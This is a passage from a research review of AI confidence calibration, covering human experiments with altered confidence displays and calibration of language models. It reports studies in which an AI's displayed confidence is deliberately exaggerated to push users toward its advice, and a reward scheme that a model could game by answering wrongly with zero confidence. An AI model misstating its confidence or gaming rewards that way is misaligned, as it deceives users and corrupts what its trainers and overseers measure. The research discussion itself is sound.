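
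In a second experiment with 600 people, Marusich and colleagues found no meaningful difference between formats, whether they compared a single probability with a range or a needle on a dial with a plot of dots.

These experiments compared giving people uncertainty information with giving them none, so they don't show that its calibration mattered. Marusich and colleagues describe the uncertainty as well calibrated because the AI's correct predictions had low Brier scores and its wrong ones had high scores. But a probability on the right side of 50% always scores below 0.25 and one on the wrong side scores above it, so an overconfident AI would show the same pattern.

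*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) compared calibrated with miscalibrated confidence, but used those words in an unusual sense. In the study, 184 adults were given 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. They answered each puzzle alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The advice was right on ten puzzles. The researchers called it calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence (eight puzzles), and miscalibrated if it was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence (seven puzzles). After people saw the advice, their accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the calibrated puzzles but by only 2 on the miscalibrated ones.

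An aid that is perfectly calibrated in the usual sense would still often count as miscalibrated by this definition, because one in five of the answers it gives with 80% confidence is wrong, and each of those is a confident mistake. The experiment therefore measures the harm done when confidence is misleading in a particular case.

Much of the result comes simply from people following confident advice and ignoring hesitant advice. Fregosi and colleagues calculated the ratio of wrong answers people kept despite correct advice to wrong answers they corrected. A ratio of 1 means the two were equally common. The ratio was 0.53 for high-confidence advice and 5.96 for low-confidence advice. The ratios for calibrated advice (0.54) and miscalibrated advice (6.29) were close to these, because correct advice counts as calibrated only when its confidence is high. Everyone also saw the same advice and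 label for a given puzzle, so differences in difficulty between puzzles could explain part of the 18-point gap.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people answering questions together with AI and found that confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched answers. Explanations that referred to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

### Exaggerated confidence

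If people give good advice too little weight, stating it more strongly might improve their decisions. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this on the four tasks that Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez later used to study alignment: cities, paintings, sarcasm and income. The "AI" advice was again an average of other people's answers. In the first round of data, 246 people were right between 64% and 73% of the time on their own, depending on the task, and between 74% and 77% after seeing the advice. The advice was about 80% accurate, so on average people would have done better by copying it.

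People changed their response only about half the time, so Vodrahalli and colleagues modelled their behaviour in two stages. One small neural network predicts whether a person will change their response, and another predicts by how much. Both use the person's initial confidence, the AI's confidence, whether the person and the AI favour the same answer, and characteristics such as age and sex.

The researchers then looked for the change to the AI's confidence that would most improve the simulated users' final answers. For the answer that the AI favours, the displayed confidence is

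logit(displayed) = α · logit(original) + β,

where neither α nor β can be negative. In the LLO function, a positive β always favours the same class. Here it strengthens whichever answer the AI prefers, so the AI's accuracy doesn't change. With α = 1 and β = 1, for example, 60% becomes 80% and 75% becomes 89%. The fitted β was large, so even answers that the AI barely preferred came with substantial confidence.

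In an invented example of how this can help, a user is 70% sure that a painting is Baroque, while the AI gives a 75% chance that it is Renaissance. The user gives the AI's log-odds half the weight of their own. The combined log-odds are 0.85 − 0.55 = 0.30 in favour of Baroque, or 57%, so the user keeps their answer. If the AI displays 89% instead, the combined log-odds are 0.85 − 1.05 = −0.20, and the user switches to Renaissance with 55% confidence. If the user is right 70% of the time and the AI 75%, and they err independently, the AI is right in 56% of such disagreements. Switching therefore helps on average, although it gives the wrong answer in the other 44%.

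Vodrahalli and colleagues showed new participants, 50 for each task, either the original or the altered confidence. Accuracy improved more with the altered version on nearly every task. They repeated the test in the UK with two tasks, again with 50 people for each. Final accuracy was 8.5 percentage points higher with altered confidence for paintings and 1.7 points higher for cities. The combined US and UK gain in accuracy was statistically significant (p = 0.009), but the groups were too small to estimate its size well.

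The gain depends on the advice being better than the user's own judgment. The advice was right on 90% of the paintings and 87% of the cities, and the simulations predicted smaller gains from less accurate advice. Vodrahalli and colleagues did not test experts, who might lose accuracy if an aid's exaggerated confidence led them to abandon correct answers.

The obvious objection is that the display misinforms its users. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that it can mislead people and say that the method isn't ready for practical use. Fregosi and colleagues warn that distorted confidence could make people follow wrong advice when the stakes are high. Suppose the aid displays 89% for cases in which it is right 75% of the time. The user with the 80% threshold acts on all of them, and for every hundred cases gains 75 units and loses 25 × 4 = 100, a net loss of 25 units. A developer could tune the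 display to this user's gains and losses, but it would then be wrong for users with different ones. Calibrated probabilities let each user apply their own threshold.

Exaggeration may also stop working as users gain experience. In the experiments by Vodrahalli and colleagues, people never learned whether individual answers were right. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) gave 200 people immediate feedback on 50 trials. Each person watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, saw an AI's answer about which colour was most common, and judged from its stated confidence whether the answer was right. The colours were equally common, so the confidence was the only useful clue. In every group the AI was right half the time.

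| AI's confidence | Accuracy of users, first ten trials | Accuracy of users, last ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, so that low confidence means the AI is probably right | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people who started with an overconfident AI did as well as people with the standard AI. People found reversed confidence much harder to learn, and 44% of those shown it were still no more than 60% accurate over the last 20 trials.

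Li and Steyvers explain the learning with the LLO function. A user who sees confidence c expects the AI to be right with probability v, where

logit v = b + w · logit c.

After each trial, the user subtracts v from the outcome, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. They change b by a learning rate times this error, and w by a learning rate times the error times logit c. The average user started with b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, so when the AI gave 80% they expected it to be right 83% of the time. Suppose the AI is wrong and the learning rate is 0.2 for both parameters. Then b falls to 0.43 and w to 0.46, and the next time the AI gives 80% the user expects it to be right 75% of the time.

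Doctors would probably learn more slowly than people did in this experiment, because doctors rarely find out within seconds whether an aid was right and because the AI's confidence in the experiment separated right from wrong answers unusually well. A perfect observer could have been right 97% of the time.

### A less accurate aid can be more useful

An aid that is often wrong can still help if its confidence is low when it is wrong. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call this metacognitive sensitivity and measure it as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. This chance, the AUC, is 50% if confidence is unrelated to correctness and 100% if every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

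Suppose a user is right with probability c on every case and knows how often the aid is right at each level of confidence. The user accepts the aid's answer only when it is more likely to be right than their own. Li and Steyvers assume that the log-odds of the aid's confidence follow one bell curve for right answers and another, equally wide, for wrong answers. The centres of the curves are d standard deviations apart. If the aid's accuracy is θ, final accuracy is

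c · [θ Φ(r) + (1 − θ) Φ(r + d)] + θ · [1 − Φ(r)],

with r = (logit c − logit θ)/d − d/2.

The user rejects a share Φ(r) of the aid's right answers and a share Φ(r + d) of its wrong answers, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table applies the formula to a user who is right 55% of the time without the aid.

| Per 100 cases | Aid with 55% accuracy and 99% AUC | Aid with 66% accuracy and 76% AUC |
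|---|---|---|
| Right answers from the aid that the user accepts | 52.3 | 54.9 |
| Answers from the aid that the user rejects | 45.5 | 28.6 |
| Rejected cases that the user gets right alone | 25.0 | 15.7 |
| Total right | 77.3 | 70.6 |

For the first aid, d is 3.29 and r is −1.645, so the user accepts 95% of its right answers and rejects 95% of its wrong ones. For the second aid, d is 1.0 and r is −0.96, so the user accepts 83% of its right answers but rejects only 51% of its wrong ones. The first aid leads to better decisions even though it is 11 points less accurate.

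An experiment with 110 people gave similar results. They judged which of four colours was most common in an animation, saw an AI's answer and confidence, and could then revise their own answer. Their average accuracy before seeing the AI's answer was 55%. Among people shown a 66% accurate AI, final accuracy was 67%, 69%, 73% and 78% when the AI's AUC was 50%, 76%, 89% and 99%, respectively. Final accuracy was also 78% among people shown a 55% accurate AI with an AUC of 99%. Each group had only 21 to 23 people, but those shown the 55% accurate AI did significantly better than those shown any of the three 66% accurate AIs with a lower AUC.

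Such an extreme case is unlikely with blood cells, because there are only two classes. An aid that was wrong on 45% of the cells but had an AUC of 99% could become almost perfect by reversing its least confident answers. With four colours, ruling out one answer still leaves three possibilities.

A milder version can occur with two classes, even if both aids are perfectly calibrated. For example, one aid might be certain, and right, on half of the cells and have 50% confidence on the rest, so that its accuracy is 75%. Another might have 78% confidence in every answer and be right 78% of the time. A user who is right on 70% of each kind of cell can accept the first aid's certain answers and judge the other cells alone, reaching an accuracy of 50% + 0.7 × 50% = 85%. With the second aid, the user can do no better than follow it and reach 78%. The first aid has the higher resolution, 0.125 compared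 with 0.078.

### How an aid changes the user's own confidence

Users can apply such rules only if they know how reliable their own judgment is, and working with an AI can distort this knowledge. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, had 270 people judge whether individuals earned more than $50,000 a year. Each person made 40 judgments alone, 40 alongside an AI and then 40 more alone. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its average confidence was also about 80%. In the middle stage, the AI advised some people. For others, whichever of the person and the AI was more confident decided each case, and for the rest, the AI decided while the person watched. People always stated their own answer and confidence before they saw the AI's.

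People's average confidence moved towards the AI's while they worked with it (an effect of 0.42 standard deviations) and was still closer to it afterwards (0.30). The AI's role made no significant difference, so people's confidence shifted even when they only watched the AI. Their accuracy stayed at about 64%.

This drift can improve or harm calibration, depending on where the person starts. In the middle stage, 201 of the 270 people were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards its 80% confidence widened the gap between their confidence and their accuracy. Another 25 were overconfident and more confident than the AI, so moving towards it narrowed the gap. The correlation between people's accuracy and their confidence was weak at first (0.17) and near zero in the later stages (0.06 and 0.03).

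People's confidence drifted less toward the AI's when they were told immediately whether their answers were right. Without this feedback, their confidence in the final stage was still much closer to the AI's than at the start (an effect of 0.41). With feedback, the remaining difference was not statistically significant. Li and colleagues had no group that worked without an AI throughout, so practice may explain some of the change.

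A person's calibration also affects how much they gain from an AI. In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) asked 732 people to estimate the probability that the person in each of 160 photographs was over 21. A randomly chosen 493 saw an AI's probability on half of the photographs. The AI was more accurate than about 94% of people working alone. Average accuracy was 65.5% without the AI's help and 6.9 percentage points higher with it, but 68% of the people who had its help did worse than they would have by copying it.

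Caplin and colleagues defined a person's miscalibration as the gap between average confidence and accuracy, measured on photographs the person judged without AI help. About four fifths of people were overconfident. Among people of equal ability, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 1.4 points more from the AI, equal to a fifth of the average gain. People with low ability but good calibration gained the most, nearly 10 points. By the same estimates, people with high ability but poor calibration would gain under 3 points.

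The likely reason is that people compare the AI's reliability with their own. Someone who is right 60% of the time but thinks they are right 85% of the time will tend to override an AI that is right 75% of the time. Someone who knows they are right 60% of the time will follow the AI and gain 15 percentage points. Consistent with this, overconfident people lost more on photographs where the AI was right, and less confident people lost more where it was wrong. The researchers measured people's calibration but did not change it, so some related trait could explain part of the difference. Controlling for scores on a reasoning test hardly changed the estimate.

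### One network, three displays

If people's confidence moves towards an AI's, an underconfident AI might make overconfident people better calibrated. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* reports a preregistered test of this idea with 300 novices and the 94% accurate blood-cell network, which was underconfident because it had been trained on human judgments.

The novices first studied 40 labelled cells. They then judged the probability that each of 100 cells was a blast and learned the true class after each judgment. In the next phase, they judged another 100 cells and saw the network's output after each judgment instead of the true class. In the last phase, they judged cells without feedback or the network's output, and more accurate probabilities gave them a better chance of a $4 bonus. The comparison uses the first 100 judgments and the judgments of 120 cells from the last phase.

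Three groups of 100 novices saw different versions of the network's output. One group saw its original, cautious probabilities, another saw recalibrated probabilities, and the third saw only the class, "blast" or "non-blast". The classifications were the same for every group, and the researchers told everyone that the network was about 94% accurate.

| Display | Calibration error (reliability), first phase | Change by last phase | Accuracy, first phase | Change by last phase |
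|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, too cautious | 0.063 | −0.020 | 70.3% | +3.8 points |
| Recalibrated | 0.062 | About zero | 69.2% | +3.0 points |
| Class only | 0.067 | About zero | 67.3% | +2.6 points |

Only the cautious display improved calibration, reducing the error to about 0.041 (95% interval for the change: −0.030 to −0.011). The typical gap between stated probability and observed frequency therefore fell from 25 to 20 percentage points. This improvement was clearly larger than in either of the other groups. Accuracy rose by similar amounts in all three groups. Resolution rose slightly more with the cautious display, but the difference between groups could easily be due to chance.

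The improvement came from less extreme answers. The share of judgments at 10% or below, or at 90% or above, fell from almost half to less than 40%. The average α in the LLO function rose from 0.29 to 0.55 with the cautious display and hardly changed with the others. The novices were still overconfident with the cautious display, but much less so. Leaving β aside, a stated 90% corresponded to a calibrated probability of about 65% before the display and 77% with it.

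The recalibrated display probably failed because it was so similar to showing the class alone. A 94% accurate network has to be nearly certain about most cells to be well calibrated, so it seldom gives novices an example of moderate confidence. The cautious network's probabilities were too moderate for its own accuracy but closer to what the novices' 70% accuracy warranted. Showing those probabilities to people who are already cautious might make them worse calibrated.

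Hegeman and colleagues tested the novices in the same session, so it is unclear whether the improvement lasts. They also had no group that was only told to give less extreme answers, so they could not tell whether the novices learned anything from the network's probabilities that they would not have learned from that advice.

### Did the novices learn which cells are hard?

The novices who saw the cautious display could have improved either by moving all their answers towards 50% or by learning which cells deserve less confidence. The second would be more valuable, because it would help them decide which cells to recheck. Measuring accuracy wouldn't show which had happened, because a person can become less sure about the hard cells without changing any classification.

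Hegeman and colleagues compared the judgments using a criterion due to the statistician David Blackwell. One set of calibrated probabilities is Blackwell more informative than another if it leads to decisions that are at least as good whatever the costs and benefits. For two classes, this can be checked one threshold at a time. The value of a set of probabilities q at threshold t is

V(t) = average of max(q − t, 0),

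the measure that Hegeman and colleagues applied to the two aids with equal resolution. If two sets have the same average probability, the first is more informative when its V(t) is at least as high at every threshold. Neither of those two aids was more informative than the other, because one was better at a threshold of 25% and the other at 50%.

The criterion is useful here because the researchers first recalibrated each person's judgments separately for each phase. For example, a hypothetical novice might give half of the cells a 90% chance of being blasts and the rest a 10% chance, when the actual proportions are 75% and 25%. If the novice learns only to be more cautious, the answers become 75% and 25%. Recalibration turns both sets of answers into 75% and 25%, so the comparison shows no gain in information.

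Now suppose the novice learns to tell easy cells from hard ones. The cells in the upper half split equally into groups with 95% and 55% blasts, and those in the lower half into groups with 5% and 45%. The recalibrated probabilities still average 50% but are more spread out.

| Threshold | V(t) after learning only caution | V(t) after learning which cells are hard |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.300 | 0.3375 |
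| 50% | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 60% | 0.075 | 0.0875 |
| 80% | 0 | 0.0375 |

The two columns match at the 50% threshold because the novice's accuracy is 75% either way. At the other thresholds, a novice who knows which cells are hard makes better decisions. At 80%, for example, the novice who has learned only caution never acts, while the one who knows which cells are hard can act on the cells at 95%.

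In the real data, the recalibrated judgments became slightly more spread out in all three groups but remained far less spread out than the network's. The increase was not noticeably larger in the two groups that saw probabilities than in the group that saw only classes. Novices who saw the cautious display therefore seem to have adopted its general level of certainty without learning which cells were difficult for the network. This fits the drift that Li and colleagues found.

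This evidence is weaker than the calibration result because Hegeman and colleagues did not preregister the comparison and judged it from graphs of the pooled answers, without a statistical test. Some individuals may have learned to recognise hard cells without visibly changing the pooled results. However, the groups did not clearly differ in accuracy or resolution, which is consistent with the graphs.

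### Decisions now and judgment later

Vodrahalli and colleagues found that exaggerated confidence helped people, while Hegeman and colleagues found that overly cautious confidence did. The results are compatible because the experiments measured different things. Vodrahalli and colleagues scored decisions that people made while they could see the advice. Those people underused good advice, and exaggeration made them follow it more often. Hegeman and colleagues measured whether people's own probabilities had become better calibrated after they removed the network. Those people were overconfident, and the cautious display gave them a more suitable level of certainty to imitate.

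Each display could do harm in the other setting. An overly cautious aid could keep a doctor from acting on reliable classifications, and one that exaggerates its confidence could leave users more overconfident when they later work alone. Neither experiment tested these effects, because the novices never revised a judgment after seeing the network's output, and Vodrahalli and colleagues did not test people again without the advice.

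A hospital could avoid the conflict by using calibrated probabilities for patients and cautious ones for training. Hegeman and colleagues say their result does not justify secretly misreporting a model's uncertainty. They want the calibrated probability to remain available and any altered version to be labelled with its purpose.

Telling users that the displayed confidence is exaggerated would probably weaken the effect, since a user who knows that a displayed 89% means 75% can convert it back. Disclosure may matter less for a cautious training display. The novices knew that the network was about 94% accurate, and their calibration still improved. They did not have to believe its probabilities were right to learn from them how sure to be. Whether the display would work as well with an explicit label remains to be tested.

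## Language models as decision aids

Accuracy, calibration and agreement with human uncertainty are harder to measure for a language model than for an image classifier, because the model writes text instead of giving a number for every class. A doctor who asks whether a patient's results suggest leukaemia may get three paragraphs with a recommendation and a caveat. To measure accuracy, someone has to judge whether the text is right, and the result can depend on the judge. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested models from six companies and found that several conclusions were sensitive to the automatic grader. To measure calibration, researchers first have to decide how to get a probability from the model. To measure agreement, they need a set of answers that people and the model share, which is difficult because the same answer may appear in different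 words, such as "blast" and "an immature cell".

### Four ways to read a probability

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. For a multiple-choice question, researchers can take the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D at the answer position and rescale them to add up to 1. In free text, an answer's probability is split among its different wordings. *I-CALM* (2026) notes that scores built from token probabilities also depend on how the tokens are combined and on the length of the answer. Researchers can instead show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read the probability of "true".

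Researchers can take the other three readings from the model's text alone. They can ask the model for a percentage, ask it the same question many times and count how often it gives the same answer, or take a hedge such as "probably" and ask people what probability it conveys.

These readings can disagree widely about one case. Suppose a model that reasons in writing before answering sees a photograph of a cell. In ten attempts, seven chains of reasoning conclude "blast" and three conclude "non-blast". Once a chain has reached its conclusion, the final answer almost always matches it, so the token probability of that answer is 99%. The overall chance that the model answers "blast" is an average over the chains r:

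P(blast) = Σᵣ P(r) · P(blast | r) = 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 ≈ 0.70.

The table adds an invented percentage and hedge for an attempt that ended in "blast".

| Reading | Probability of blast | Does the user with an 80% threshold act? |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability after one chain of reasoning | 99% | Yes |
| Percentage that the model states | 90% | Yes |
| Share of ten attempts | 70% | No |
| "This is probably a blast", as readers understand it | 60% to 85% | Depends on the reader |

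In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) observed the problem described in the first row. Token probabilities taken after reasoning had an ECE of 0.36 on questions that the model answered with 63% accuracy. They attribute this miscalibration to the model committing to an answer while it reasons.

Researchers disagree about which measure of a model's confidence is best. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared four measures on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by repeated answers, hedges and stated percentages. Calibration was better in English than in the other languages. This order may not hold for free text, where token probabilities differ much more from the chance that an answer is right, according to *Annotation-Efficient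 Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025).

The ranking also depends on the measure. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared confidence readings on 50 graduate-level science questions. Agreement among repeated answers correlated best with correctness (0.31, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence), but stated confidence was better for choosing which answers to reject. With so few questions, either difference could be due to chance. A larger comparison, *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), found that agreement among repeated answers had about twice the resolution of stated confidence but took about ten times as much computation. Repeating a question can't reveal an error that the model makes every time.

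### How training changes calibration

Developers usually train a language model first to predict text and then to give answers that people like. In the second stage, called preference training, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Calibrating the Evaluator* (2026) describes earlier work showing that reward models give higher scores to confident answers. Correcting this bias lowered ECE without reducing accuracy.

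Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, can improve or worsen calibration depending on how confidence is measured. Terranova and colleagues compared models before and after tuning. Confidence measured from token probabilities or repeated answers became better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but worse calibrated. The percentages and hedges that the models gave users became better calibrated.

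Reasoning models also go through training on problems with checkable answers, where a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. A lucky guess earns as much as a certain answer, and the stated confidence earns nothing. Damani and colleagues added a Brier penalty for the confidence. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

R = c − (q − c)².

For an answer with probability p of being right, the expected reward is

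p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (p − q)².

The best confidence is therefore q = p, which gives an average reward of p². Since p² rises with p, the model also maximizes its reward by giving the answer most likely to be right. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get the maximum reward of zero by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Combining the reward for correctness with a logarithmic penalty instead doesn't remove this incentive. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would get 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the zero for a deliberate mistake.

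Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so many questions lacked the information needed to answer with certainty. They also tested the models on six other sets of questions.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on other sets | ECE on other sets |
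|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, plus a second model that predicts errors | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On both kinds of test, the right-or-wrong model's ECE and Brier score almost equal its error rate. A model that assigned 100% confidence to every answer would get the same results. The right-or-wrong model's ECE on HotpotQA fell during training only because its accuracy rose towards the confidence it already assigned.

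The Brier penalty nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA, but an ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large. Most of the gain came from adding the penalty to the reward rather than from having the model reason about its uncertainty. On HotpotQA, such reasoning lowered the ECE of the model rewarded only for correctness from 0.37 to 0.34, while the model trained with the penalty had an ECE of 0.09 even without it.

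Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in this experiment, but *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that rewards combining correctness and confidence noticeably reduce performance on mathematics. In the mathematics experiment by Damani and colleagues, accuracy was almost unchanged on the training topic (72.7%, compared with 72.9%) but lower on other topics (50.9%, compared with 52.5%). *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) supports the finding that such rewards improve calibration. Rewarding only correctness produced the most overconfidence of the schemes it tested, while Brier-type rewards produced good calibration in a model with 3 billion parameters. These experiments don't show how the rewards would affect commercial models, which are much larger.

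### Calibration of recent models

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of solving. On the 87 problems that were well posed and still open, it estimated its chance of success at 61.7% on average, but it solved nine (10.3%). Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.513, and its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by giving every problem a 50% chance.

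The estimates still helped to rank the problems. A solved problem had a higher estimate than an unsolved one 71% of the time. The model solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more, and five of the other 70. A mathematician could use the estimates to decide what to try first, but not to predict the number of proofs. The list probably exaggerates the model's general overconfidence, because choosing problems with high estimates also selects ones the model overrates.

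On easier questions, models can be well calibrated or even underconfident. In a chart-reading test by Sánchez, GPT-5.6's average stated confidence was 97.9% and its accuracy was 97.1%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was equally accurate, but its average stated confidence was only 89.3%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was overconfident, with average stated confidence of 97.8% and accuracy of 84.3%. The test had only 34 questions, each in three versions, so small differences mean little.

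*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models from 2024 and 2025 showed the same hard-easy effect that psychologists find in people. The models were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. Their average confidence was 88% and their average accuracy was 79%. The effect arises when confidence changes less than accuracy as questions get harder.

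To vary difficulty within one task, Michael and colleagues asked models to guess a person's age at death from their sex and minimum age, and to estimate the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. They took the true probabilities from US life tables. For the one-year range, the average stated probability was 34.2%, when the correct figure was 9.6%. Over the whole task, reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the others, although their guesses were hardly better. This is compatible with the results on right-or-wrong rewards, because the models differed in much more than whether they were trained with such rewards, and the task suits a model that can work through a probability step by step.

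A more accurate model can be worse calibrated. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and an open 32-billion-parameter model on 300 questions. Gemini was more accurate, but its stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.248, compared with 0.125 for the open model.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, also report that the most accurate of 15 models was not the best calibrated, but their evidence is weaker. The two models in question, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, both had Brier scores of 0.103, and the Brier score combines calibration with resolution. The differences among the other models were much larger. Five of the 15 scored worse than a model that guessed at random among the four options and always stated 25%.

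### Agreement with annotators

A language model can be asked to predict how people would divide over a label, which an ordinary classifier can't do. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared this with sampling on five sets of human labels: one for hate speech, one for preferences between chatbot answers and three for emotions in online comments. The models had between 8 and 671 billion parameters. In one condition, a model estimated the share of annotators who would choose a label. In the other, it gave the most likely label ten times, and the researchers counted the answers.

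Asking for the share matched the annotators more closely than sampling did in 98% of comparisons on items that divided people and in 93% on randomly chosen items. Sampling was better at predicting the majority label. These results make sense because a model that correctly identifies a 60% majority should give that label all ten times, which makes the annotators look unanimous.

Whether reasoning helped depended on how the model had learned to reason. The table shows the gap between the predicted and actual share of annotators on the divided items, averaged over the five datasets. The prompts contained either zero or five examples.

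| Model | Gap, no examples | Gap, five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Preference-trained, answers at once | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Preference-trained, told to reason step by step | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Trained to reason with right-or-wrong rewards | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| ModernBERT, a small model fine-tuned on annotators' shares | 0.16 | – |

Step-by-step reasoning brought preference-trained models closer to people when the prompt had no examples. Models trained with right-or-wrong rewards did worse than models prompted to reason, but without examples they did slightly better than models that answered immediately. Making them reason for longer did not reliably improve their results. Ni and colleagues read a sample of the reasoning and found that, in 85% of cases, the reasoning from models trained with right-or-wrong rewards assumed that everyone would apply the labelling guidelines in the same way, whereas the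 reasoning from preference-trained models took people's different backgrounds into account.

On divided items, the large models were off by 21 to 26 points on average, which is worse than always answering 50%. Between a third and half of the annotators had chosen the minority label on each of these items, so an answer of 50% would never be more than 17 points off. The models also weren't good at identifying which items divide people, though a constant 50% can't do this at all. When the prompt had no examples, the correlation between the variance they predicted and that of the human labels on randomly chosen items averaged between 0.10 and 0.37, depending on the dataset and type of reasoning.

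The success of ModernBERT suggests that thousands of human labels can help more than a larger model. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) used rewards to train judge models, which evaluate other models' answers, to match the distribution of human preferences. With a Brier reward, the judge based on Qwen-2.5-7B agreed with people 86% of the time and had the lowest ECE and Brier score of the methods tested. Calibration and agreement improved together because both were measured against human preferences.

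*Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* instead compared the uncertainty of 30 open models with that of people answering general-knowledge, reading-comprehension and survey questions. It measured human uncertainty by the entropy of people's answers and, for general knowledge, by how long they took. The correlations were generally weak to moderate. Instruction tuning significantly worsened both calibration and agreement with human uncertainty. Human uncertainty was easier to predict from the models' internal activity than from their output probabilities, so some of the information about what people find hard may not reach the output.

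### What readers infer from the text

A model with well-calibrated token probabilities may still mislead its users, because they see only the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured the gap between models' confidence in their answers and the confidence of 301 people in those answers. Each person read a model's answers and explanations for 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

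The models' token-based confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs of 0.75, 0.75 and 0.78. Readers of the ordinary explanations did little better than chance, with AUCs of 0.59, 0.60 and 0.59. Their estimates also had a much higher ECE than the models' confidence, and on the multiple-choice questions they mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. Part of this overestimation may come from the choice of questions, which included many on which the models were unsure. As a result, GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% and PaLM 2 on 50%, and readers got no feedback that could have taught them this.

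In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues began each answer with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and followed it with a long explanation, a short one or none. Readers were more confident in answers that expressed more certainty. Longer explanations also raised their confidence, but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones (AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none).

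The researchers then simulated a model whose wording matched its confidence. They set two cut-offs on the token-based confidence and kept only the judgments in which the reader had happened to see the matching phrase. For example, when the model's confidence was low, they kept judgments with "I am not sure" and discarded those with "I am sure". In the remaining judgments, readers' calibration and discrimination were closer to the model's.

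Better estimates did not lead to better answers. On the multiple-choice questions, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time. Knowing that a model is unsure helps only if the user has a better alternative, such as their own expertise or a source to check.

Hedges can improve people's decisions. In a 2024 experiment, Kim and colleagues had people answer medical questions with the help of a fictional AI search engine. First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people agree with the AI less often and answer more accurately. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) adapts the measures from that experiment and also records whether people follow the model's links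 or search for themselves. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but that citations can raise trust even when they support an answer poorly.

A developer who wants a model's hedges to match its confidence also needs to know how readers interpret them. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) takes its phrases from a meta-analysis of how people interpret 35 expressions, from "impossible" to "definite". Each phrase can convey a wide range of confidence, which is lost when it is assigned a single number. Terranova and colleagues asked up to ten native speakers of each language studied for the lowest and highest confidence that a phrase could convey. The average range was 23 percentage points in English and 29 in Hindi. Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher values to expressions of very low confidence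 than speakers of the other languages, and Japanese speakers gave lower values to expressions of high confidence. A literal translation of a well-chosen English hedge could therefore convey the wrong probability.

### How far the findings from image classifiers carry over

Several findings about image classifiers also hold for language models. An accurate model can be badly calibrated, and badly calibrated probabilities can still be useful for ranking cases. Training towards a single right answer, whether with hard labels or right-or-wrong rewards, tends to make models overconfident. Training on the distribution of people's answers brings a model's predictions closer to that distribution.

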